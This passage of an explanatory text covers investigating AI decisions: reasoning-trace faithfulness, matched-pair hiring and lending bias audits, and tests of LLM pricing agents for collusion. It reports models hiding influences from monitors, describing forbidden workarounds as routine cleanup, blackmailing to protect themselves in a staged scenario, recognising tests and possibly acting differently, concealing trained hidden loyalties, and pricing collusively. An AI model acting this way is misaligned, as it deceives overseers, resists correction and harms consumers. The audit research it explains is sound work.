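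Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, some almost empty, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap largely closed in several tests, but not in all. In one set of health questions, adding the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent medical rationale.

A long trace is not necessarily faithful. In Anthropic's study of Claude and DeepSeek R1, the traces that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it. Making Alder's model reason for longer may reveal more evidence, but the investigator would then be reading a different trace from the one that preceded the price on 14 June.

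### Incriminating and innocent traces

Suppose the trace for 14 June had instead read: "Birch is at £26. Undercutting would start a price war, so hold." This would be valuable because it would show that the model had Birch's price and wrote down a reason for matching it before setting its own. The investigator would still have to find out whether that reason affected the price.

Macar and colleagues studied a similar question using a staged scenario where models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers removed these sentences and had the model rewrite the rest, repeating this until the idea no longer returned. This hardly changed the models' decisions to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. An investigator can do the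 same with Alder's trace by removing the remark about a price war, regenerating the rest a few hundred times, and checking whether £26 becomes less common.

A trace can also contain incriminating words when the model did nothing wrong overall. OpenAI found that its monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's coding work because the traces contained improper shortcuts that the model had tried and then reversed. Astra, by contrast, sometimes described a forbidden workaround as routine code cleanup. A search of Alder's traces for words like "collude" could therefore miss the relevant passages, and a quotation from the middle of a trace may describe an option that the model later dropped.

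An innocent trace is usually much weaker evidence than an incriminating one. Suppose Birch's price affected Alder's on 100 of 200 nights. Suppose also that the trace mentions Birch's price on 25% of the nights when it mattered, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, and on 2% of the nights when it didn't.

| | Trace cites Birch's price | Trace does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's price affected Alder's | 25 nights | 75 nights |
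| Birch's price had no effect | 2 nights | 98 nights |

If the trace cites Birch's price, the chance that the price mattered rises from 50% to 93%, because it mattered on 25 of the 27 nights with such a trace. If the trace doesn't cite the price, the chance falls only to 43%, or 75 nights out of 173. The 2% rate of false citations is an assumption, and the value of an incriminating trace depends heavily on it. If the rate were 20%, as it might be when the prompt orders the model to disclose influences, an incriminating trace would raise the chance only to 56%.

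Reading more traces that don't mention Birch's price may not help much. If each trace had an independent 25% chance of citing the price whenever it affected the model, thirty traces in a row without a mention would be strong evidence that the price had no effect. But a model may leave out the same factor every time, as Qwen3-8B did with the patient's sex.

The investigator can test the model that set the price to find out how much it means when a trace doesn't mention Birch's price. Suppose the model returns £26 in 62% of runs when the prompt contains Birch's price and in 20% when it doesn't. By the formula above, Birch's price influenced at least 68% of the £26 results in the first group. If only 10% of the traces from that group's £26 runs give Birch's price as a reason, its absence from a trace is very weak evidence that it had no influence. If 70% do, its absence is stronger evidence,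 although the test describes the traces as a group and can't establish what happened on one particular night. The test requires full traces rather than a provider's summaries.

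## Changing the inputs and watching the outputs

An auditor who has no reasoning traces, or doesn't trust them, can still find out whether a factor affects a model's output by changing only that factor. The model that screens job applications for Alder's owner is a good first case because it returns a yes or no. Economists have tested human employers this way for decades by sending out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

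### Matched pairs

The auditor should write down the suspected factor and the outcome to compare before running anything. Suppose the factor is the applicant's sex and the outcome is whether the model passes the application on for interview. The auditor takes 400 real applications from Alder's logs and makes two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, changing the pronouns to match. Each version goes to the model in a separate conversation, with the instructions, model version and settings that Alder used. Because the random draw can change a decision, the auditor runs every version five times and records the majority decision. Suppose these are the results:

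| | Woman's version passes | Woman's version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version passes | 150 pairs | 46 pairs |
| Man's version fails | 22 pairs | 182 pairs |

The men's versions pass in 196 of 400 cases, or 49%, and the women's in 172, or 43%, so the gap is 6 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, the auditor can ignore the 332 pairs in which both versions got the same decision, since they favour neither sex. In the other 68, if sex made no difference, each pair would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, and the split should be close to 34 each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

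χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (46 − 22)² / (46 + 22) = 8.47

where b and c are the numbers of pairs that favour only the first group and only the second. The corresponding p-value is about 0.004, which means that if sex had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand. Some statisticians subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 7.78 and a p-value of about 0.005. An expert witness should say which version they used, because the other side's expert may use the other one. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points.

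Running each version five times makes its decision more reliable, but there are still only 400 pairs. Counting the runs as 2,000 separate pairs would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The auditor also has to account for the number of factors tested. With a threshold of 0.05, someone who tests twenty factors that have no effect still has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The result for sex stands if it was one of five factors, where the threshold is 0.01, but not if it was one of twenty, where the threshold is 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With either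 method, the auditor must disclose every factor they tried, including those that showed no significant effect.

### What a gap proves

The two versions differ only in the name and pronouns, so a gap this unlikely to be chance is good evidence that the model's decisions depend on them. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for disparate impact, could not establish this, and it would not flag the gap here because the women's pass rate is 88% of the men's. Matched pairs suit a claim of disparate treatment because they test whether the model treats otherwise identical applications differently.

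The result describes 400 applications together, so it doesn't show that any particular woman lost an interview because of her sex. To investigate one woman's rejection, the auditor can run her application 100 times as she sent it and 100 times with a man's name. If it passes 30 times in the first set and 55 times in the second, her sex probably lowered her chances, though she might have failed anyway.

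Neither test shows a purpose. The model may have picked up the pattern from its training text, and Alder's owner may not know about it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, points out that courts already infer intent from objective evidence such as systematic, goal-directed behaviour. A steady 6-point gap is systematic, but it would look the same whether somebody wanted it or nobody had checked. Better evidence of purpose would be a line in the instructions about preferring men, or an email showing that the owner saw these results in March and was still using the model in June. Once the owner has read an audit, they can no longer use ignorance as a defence.

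### Audits of hiring and lending

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on 14 models, each with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's statistic for that split is about 186, compared with 8.47 for Alder, even though Alder's gap is much larger. This is because the statistic also grows with the number of pairs. It measures how strong the evidence is, so an auditor should always report the size of the gap beside it.

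None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White candidates, and several favoured Black candidates, by as much as 3.01 points. Two of the smaller gaps were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the older bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general reversal is weak. The study does show that results from auditing one model are a poor guide to another, even one from the same company.

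The direction of a bias can also depend on what the auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (November 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. Every model gave the men's versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A company's model could therefore select slightly more women for interviews and then suggest paying them less.

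But these pairs also differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. Keita and colleagues then tested the two influences separately on 300 résumés with four models, each playing first an ordinary recruiter and then a senior expert. Changing only the name, title and pronouns raised the men's pay estimates in three of the four models as recruiter and in one as expert. Changing only the adjectives raised them in all eight cases. An auditor who had run only the first experiment and reported that the models gave men higher estimates because they were men would have overstated the result.

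Lenders have to give reasons when they reject a mortgage application. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) audited language models' mortgage decisions and the reasons given for them. They took 8,373 applications that American lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompt never mentioned the applicant's race. Three of the four models, all small and open, denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

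The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in its decisions, but it gave the minority versions more reasons for denial. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% for the matched White neighbourhoods. An applicant can do little with "Other", since it identifies nothing to fix or dispute. Another model cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information.

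Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding instructions against discrimination. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut the average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it that it was a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. If Alder's owner points to a line in the prompt forbidding discrimination, that is some evidence of the owner's intent but very little evidence of how the model behaved.

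The sizes of these gaps should be treated with some caution. The prompts lacked credit scores and other facts that underwriters normally see, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They also stated the percentage of minority residents outright, which a real lender might never do. The neighbourhoods' incomes matched only to within 10%, so income differences could explain a small part of the gaps.

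### When an audit finds nothing

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, varying the names to suggest race and sex. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

A finding of no bias is weak evidence unless the auditor can show that the test would have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted gaps in some of the rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. After collecting more data, they could rule out a penalty for Black candidates larger than about 0.05 of a place in the hiring rankings, but not a similar penalty in the loan and patient rankings.

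They also found two ways an audit can mistake other effects for demographic bias. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured in those rankings, so an auditor who always lists the man first will find a bias towards men. In a side experiment on wording, the models seemed to penalise Black candidates, but the researchers then noticed that the Black and White names had been attached to different applications. On matching applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01.

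### Realistic inputs, proxies and the deployed system

A model may pass a simple test for bias and fail a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models résumés with short prompts that warned against bias, and found little bias. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that stereotypically masculine language in a job advertisement lowered the scores that models gave to women. These results are a good reason to start from Alder's logged prompts, with the real advertisement and instructions, instead of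 inventing new ones.

Real applications also contain proxies, which are details that indicate a person's sex or race without stating it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models still favoured one group, although a university may also suggest other things, such as prestige. If Alder's auditor changes Joan to John but leaves in her captaincy of the women's rugby team, the model may treat both versions as a woman's application, and the test will understate the effect of sex. Changing the team as well makes a better comparison. The auditor should then test the team on its own, since a model that ignores names might still penalise applicants for it.

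The audited system also has to be the one that made the decisions. Even if the model hasn't been silently updated, a company may filter out applicants without a degree before the model sees them, or have a person review its choices. An audit of the model alone could miss a bias in the filter, or find one that the reviewer usually corrects. The test questions should also match the format used in practice. If Alder's model ranks ten applicants at a time, the auditor should test rankings, since a clean result from yes-or-no questions may not carry over.

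### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize two applications that differ only in the name as a test of bias, and respond accordingly. Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in names that suggested race, most models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time. When the requests also described different circumstances, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. The larger gap is still small relative to $10,000, but an auditor who ran only the first version would have found almost no bias.

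Lukk gives three possible explanations for this result: the models may have noticed the test and hidden their preferences, the prompts may resemble bias tests in the models' training data, or equal shares may be the right answer when the requests are otherwise the same. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models ranked candidates equally whenever only the race or only a hobby differed. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models called 89% of both kinds a test of fairness or bias. So the experiment can't show whether the models recognised a test or treated identical people identically. Disguising the comparisons did work, since the models volunteered that they were tests of fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised ones.

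Other studies directly measure how well models can spot a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models' activations also distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts.

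A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they remark that they are being tested. But it also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, and an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to behave differently under test. A company could do the same, as Volkswagen did with the emissions software in its diesel cars.

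An investigator can reduce the risk that the model recognises the test by replaying logged applications one at a time, so that the model never sees both versions together and each prompt looks like routine work. Comparing the results with the logs also helps. If the model passes 43% of women's applications in the audit but passed 30% of the same applications in June, something differs between the two situations, though the cause may not be that the model recognised the test.

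### Searching for unknown problems

A matched-pair test requires the auditor to know what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know can have a language model search for problems by sending queries to the system and studying the answers. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested how well this works. The audited systems were 32 programs, smaller than language models, that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 programs and left the other eight without one. Some flaws made the program underestimate the risk for a certain group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age.

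OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 programs three times. It could ask a program for predictions but couldn't see inside it, and nobody told it that flaws had been planted. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and nearly always listed it first. The three runs on a given program always agreed, so the 95% interval of 80% to 99% is based on 24 programs rather than 72 runs.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test whose rules they had set in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures described something real but too small to pass. Another 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described things the researchers couldn't find in the program at all. Even with the clean programs, Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. An investigator who uses a model this way should test each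 problem it lists separately before accepting it.

The high success rate probably doesn't carry over to a model like Alder's. The planted flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script written by Liu and Yang, who knew what they had planted, found all 24. A program with 25 inputs is also far easier to search than one that accepts any text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a harder test, in which researchers trained demographic biases into language models and had an auditing agent look for them. When the agent could only query a model, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its own text. An open-ended search is therefore likely to miss the kind of bias that models usually don't mention. A matched-pair test doesn't depend on the model mentioning the bias, so an auditor should run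 one for sex, race and age whatever the open-ended search finds.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss too much. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a failure that needs an unusual trigger may never appear. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to those cases and leave the flaw in place. Queries alone also can't show whether an output comes from the model or from the filters around it.

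An auditor with access to the weights and activations could do more. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political flattery than any number of sample conversations. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results, which auditors can use to trace a problem to a decision somebody made.

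Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that queries should be the minimum for any audit and are often the best evidence available. A system's answer to a query is plainly its own conduct, whereas the meaning of code or training data is open to dispute. Queries also keep working when the company changes the underlying technology. They compare an audit to a court case that starts by assuming the company complied with the law, so the auditor must produce results that would be improbable if it had. They accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

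The legal version of this reply is that courts mostly judge what a system did and what people did with it. The objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose would work this way. On this view, a rejected job applicant has to show how the employer's system treated her, and the judge doesn't need to know which activations were involved. If a claim requires proof of the employer's intent, white-box access to the model doesn't supply evidence such as the employer's emails.

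Experiments also provide some evidence on the technical side of the dispute. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit them. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% when given a tool that generated many varied prompts for the model to complete, a higher rate than with any tool that used activations. Similarly, when Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of two of their programs, Astra's descriptions of the programs hardly improved.

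This weakens the claim that white-box access is always better, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' study was a small model that often used the tools poorly. Even with ten guesses allowed for each behaviour, it failed in 42% of runs with the best tool. That tool fed the audited model raw text without the usual chat format, which ordinary customers of a commercial provider often can't do.

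How much access an auditor needs depends on who has to prove what. An applicant who says Alder's model treats women worse can prove it with queries, because she only has to show that the gap exists. Alder's owner would find it much harder to prove that the model never considers sex. Even if the 68 pairs had split evenly, 34 each way, the 95% interval would still have allowed a gap of 4 points in either direction, and a larger gap could exist for a kind of job nobody tested.

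## Testing whether pricing agents coordinate

Matched pairs suit Alder's hiring model because applicants don't change their applications in response to its decisions, but Birch does respond to Alder's prices. An investigator who deletes Birch's price from one night's prompt can learn whether it affected Alder's price that night, but a rise from £20 to £26 over several months also depends on how each shop responded to the other's prices. To study these responses, researchers have two or more pricing agents set prices in a simulated market for hundreds of rounds.

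### The pricing game

Most of these studies use a repeated form of Bertrand competition, a textbook model in which firms choose prices and customers then decide where to buy. In each period the firms set their prices at the same time. Each then sees all the prices, along with its own sales and profit, and the next period begins. A widely used version comes from a 2020 study of simpler learning programs by the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors. With two firms, the first one sells

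q₁ = 100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = exp((2 − p) / 0.25)

Here p is a firm's price, A₁ and A₂ measure how attractive the two products are at their prices, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 makes the products close but imperfect substitutes, so the firm with the higher price loses many but not all of its customers. Each unit costs 1 to supply.

The competitive price in this game is 1.473, the Nash equilibrium, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is 1.925. Each firm earns 22.30 per period at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price.

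Both firms would therefore prefer to charge 1.925, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If one firm drops its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, its profit rises to about 41.2 and the other's falls to about 20.0. In a single period, that temptation would pull prices down. In a repeated game, the firm that cuts its price gains about 7.4 once, but if the cut sends both firms back to the competitive price, it then earns about 11.5 less in every later period. A firm that foresees this may keep its price at 1.925 without having agreed to anything.

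Researchers summarise the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model play this game with instructions to maximise profit. The average profit was 27.36, so the profit gain was (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44. The agents captured a little under half of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

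Customers can pay an unfair price even when the profit gain is low. Under another set of instructions, the same model charged 2.07 on average, more than a monopolist would, and its profit gain was only 0.01 because the high price drove away so many customers. An expert should report the price as well as the profit gain.

The score is also harder to calculate outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the demand formula. Suppose Alder earns £130 a night, and an economist estimates that it would earn £100 under competition and £160 under a monopoly. The profit gain is 0.5. If the competitive figure should have been £120, the gain is only 0.25, so the other side's expert will probably challenge that estimate first.

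### High prices from ordinary instructions

The best-known experiments with language models in this game are in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; latest version August 2026). Two GPT-4 agents, each setting prices for a different firm, competed for 300 periods. In each period an agent received its instructions, its cost, a price ceiling and the last 100 periods of market history. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote down its plans and insights and received them back in the next period. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer program.

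Fish and colleagues first tested five models with no competitor, and only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. This check matters because a model that prices badly on its own might also charge too much in a duopoly by mistake.

The main experiment compared two sets of instructions, neither of which would look suspicious in Alder's logs. Both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged experiments, including risky or aggressive ones, and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

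Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. With P2, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 28.6, a profit gain of about 0.55. With P1, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. P2's sentence about selling more at lower prices seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on. It gave them no new information, since P1 agents gave the same answer in all 20 trials when asked.

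When a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, both also priced above the competitive level, but the P2 agent earned more. A shop whose agent tends to avoid cutting prices may therefore lose money to a competitor whose agent cuts them more readily, which gives the first shop's owner a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43, so high prices are not unique to GPT-4. But they didn't run P2 on the newer model, so the replication can't confirm the effect of the wording.

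Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, retested the wording with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but only 29% of P2 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 76% of P1 runs, and the average P2 price was below the competitive level. Other models differ even more. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in over 98% of rounds, while Llama 3.1 8B, under one prompt, sold below cost most of the time. As with hiring audits, the investigator has to test the model that Alder used.

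### The strategy behind a high price

None of these prices proves collusion, at least as economists use the word. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. Such strategies produce high prices, but high prices can have other causes, such as a government price floor.

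High prices can also come from poor learning. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let two copies of a simple learning program called UCB compete with identical products. UCB learns only from its own profits and has no rule for retaliating against a competitor. Prices still stayed 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling.

The investigator needs to know why neither shop undercuts the other. If neither agent has properly tried lower prices, the high price is a mistake that either could correct alone. If each agent holds its price because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut, the price depends on a relationship between the two shops, as in a cartel. This may still be lawful tacit collusion if the owners never agreed to it, but it is the pattern that would justify a closer look at the owners.

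Fish and colleagues looked for it with a regression, which estimates how an agent's price depends on the two prices of the period before:

price = constant + γ × own previous price + δ × competitor's previous price + error

With P1, γ was 0.484 and δ was 0.103. So if the competitor cut its price by 10 cents, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, and roughly half of that reduction carried over into the following period. With P2, γ was 0.280 and δ was 0.022, and δ was barely distinguishable from zero.

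This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but it is also consistent with plain competition. In this game, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.925 is about 1.66, and to a price of 1.473 it is 1.473. A seller that always chose the most profitable reply to its competitor's last price would have a δ of about 0.4, even if it were not trying to punish its competitor.

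The measured punishment also looks too weak to deter a price cut. By the P1 estimates, an agent that cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period and then restored it would gain about 7.4 and lose less than 3 afterwards. These estimates are averages, so they could hide stronger reactions to large cuts. The agents may also have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their competitor would not have started.

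An investigator with a copy of Alder's model can run a more direct test by letting a script play Birch. In half the runs, the script charges £26 throughout. In the other half, it drops to £22 for one night and then returns to £26. Costs and demand are the same in both. Suppose these are Alder's average prices:

| | Night of the cut | 1 night later | 2 nights later | 3 nights later | 5 nights later |
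|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch stays at £26 | £25.40 | £25.30 | £25.40 | £25.30 | £25.40 |
| Birch cuts for one night | £25.40 | £22.30 | £22.80 | £23.90 | £25.20 |

The drop on the first night after Birch's cut is weak evidence of punishment, because any seller might lower its price when a competitor charges £22. By the second night, Alder's model has data showing that Birch has returned to £26, but it still charges £2.60 less than in the other runs. Only the earlier cut can explain the gap. This looks like punishment, although a cautious model might charge less because it predicts that Birch will cut again. The earlier test, in which the model is told that Birch has committed to £26 for a month, can distinguish these explanations.

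### Implanting a plan

Fish and colleagues also used the agents' written plans to study motives. Across all the sessions, the plans contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. P1 agents, which charged more, wrote about 60% of those 221 sentences. But this correlation can't show that the sentences affected prices, since the same underlying tendency could have produced both.

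Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They chose three sentences from P1 agents' plans that warned against price wars. They then reset a finished session to just before one of periods 2 to 13, so that the agent faced the same market history as before. They replaced the agent's plans with one of the three sentences, deleted its insights in case these contradicted the sentence, and had it set a price. They compared this price with the one the agent had originally set at that point. Repeating this for three sentences, 42 sessions, two agents and twelve periods gave 3,024 comparisons.

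Prices after the implant were 0.039 higher on average, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 in P2 sessions but only 0.020 in P1 sessions. Fish and colleagues suggest that P1 had already inclined its agents to avoid price wars, so the extra sentence added less.

The agent lost its insights when it gained the sentence, and the loss alone could have changed its price. Fish and colleagues largely addressed this problem with a second experiment. They again deleted the insights but implanted sentences about undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. The deletion can't explain both a rise and a fall, so the sentences' content must have mattered. A neutral sentence would have been a better control because it would have shown how much of each change came from the deletion.

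The experiment shows that a plan to avoid a price war can raise an agent's next price. It is weaker evidence about what raised prices in the original sessions, where only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war. It also covers only the early periods, before prices had settled.

If Alder's model keeps notes from night to night, the investigator can test them the same way. Suppose the notes for 13 June include the line "avoid provoking Birch". The investigator can replace this line with a neutral one of similar length, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun 14 June a few hundred times. If £26 becomes much rarer, the note contributed to the price. Finding no such note would prove little, since Riemer and colleagues greatly changed an agent's prices without making its reasoning traces look any more or less collusive.

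### Harrington's proposal

Harrington wants the law to use tests like these, and proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whether or not the firms ever communicated. The reasoning, an earlier form of Sethi's, is that courts can in principle observe a program's strategy, unlike the strategy in a manager's head.

Testers could read the program's code, which Harrington calls static testing, or feed the program inputs and record its prices, which he calls dynamic testing. Harrington accepts that reading the code will rarely work for neural networks, which leaves dynamic testing for a language model. The tester would take a representative sample of costs and demand conditions and, for each, vary only the competitors' past prices.

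It is still unclear which properties of pricing algorithms the law should prohibit, and Harrington proposes a research programme to identify them. Researchers would first run many learning algorithms in simulated markets to see which ones led to high prices. They would then look for properties that those algorithms had and the competitive ones lacked. Finally, they would rerun the markets with those properties ruled out, to check that high prices became rarer and competitive prices stayed the same.

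A useful property would have a high likelihood ratio:

LR = P(test flags the algorithm | it is collusive) / P(test flags the algorithm | it is competitive)

A test that flags 80% of collusive algorithms and 10% of competitive ones has a ratio of 8. A test for whether an algorithm lowers its price when a competitor does would flag nearly every algorithm of either kind, so its ratio would be close to 1. Harrington expects the properties that help firms collude to be largely separate from those that make pricing efficient. That is plausible for a program with separate parts for estimating demand and choosing prices, but less so for a language model, which may rely on the same general competence for both. Sethi's remedy faces the same difficulty.

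### A regret-based audit

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) doubt that dynamic testing can clear an algorithm of collusion, for much the same reasons that Casper and colleagues find queries insufficient. Hartline and colleagues instead propose auditing the data that an algorithm records while it sets real prices.

Their starting point is that a competitive seller does about as well as it can, given what its competitors charge. They measure how far a seller falls short of this with a quantity called calibrated regret:

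R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ the price in round t, c the cost of a unit, and xₜ(p) the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p, given competitors' actual prices. The symbol σ stands for a rule that swaps prices, such as "charge £22 whenever you charged £26". The regret, R, is the average extra profit per round that the best such rule would have earned. A seller passes if R shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

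In the first earlier version of Alder's market, where the cheaper shop gets all twenty customers, Alder matches Birch at £26, sells ten lights and earns £120 a night. If it had charged £22 against Birch's recorded £26, it would have sold twenty and earned £160. Its regret is therefore at least £40 a night, and Alder fails the test. In the second version, where each shop has ten loyal customers, Alder would have earned only £80 at £22, so switching to that price produces no regret.

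The formula deliberately ignores retaliation, the reason for staying at £26 in the first version. The audit detects collusion by holding Birch's prices fixed, so that a price that makes sense only because of retaliation looks like a costly mistake.

A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned from one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues show that this measure could miss collusion. In their example, a seller charges 0.30 to customers it recognises as unable to pay much, and 0.66 to everyone else, the same as its competitor. No single price that undercuts the competitor would earn it more. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

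The audit needs the seller's cost, which ordinary sales records may lack. If the regulator knows only a range, Hartline and colleagues use whichever cost in the range gives the lowest regret, which favours the seller. If £22 and £26 are the only possible prices in the first version of Alder's market, the regret is £180 − 10c, which falls to zero at a cost of £18. Alder therefore passes if the regulator can't rule out a cost that high. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), confirms that algorithms can pass by behaving as if their costs were higher than they are. Alder's wholesale invoices would establish its actual cost.

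The auditor also has to estimate what Alder would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the algorithm occasionally try other prices and record the probability of each. A language model's random sampling also produces other prices occasionally, though not by design. In the replay of 14 June, Alder's model set the price at £22 in 6% of reruns. At that rate it would charge £22 on about two nights a month, and an estimate from one month would be very rough because each of those nights would have to represent about seventeen nights.

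Hartline and colleagues concede that a seller may fail the audit because it is bad at pricing, not because it is colluding. They think it is fair to fail such a seller anyway, since known algorithms can meet the standard whatever competitors do. Under current American law, the audit would probably be more useful to a defendant than to a plaintiff. If Alder's prices were close to the best available against Birch's actual prices, they can be explained without a conspiracy. If Alder fails the audit, the plaintiff still has to prove an agreement.

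### Simulated markets and real ones

A defendant's expert will object that the simulated markets are too simple. They usually have two sellers, stable demand and no new competitors, and the same model often sets both prices. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities.

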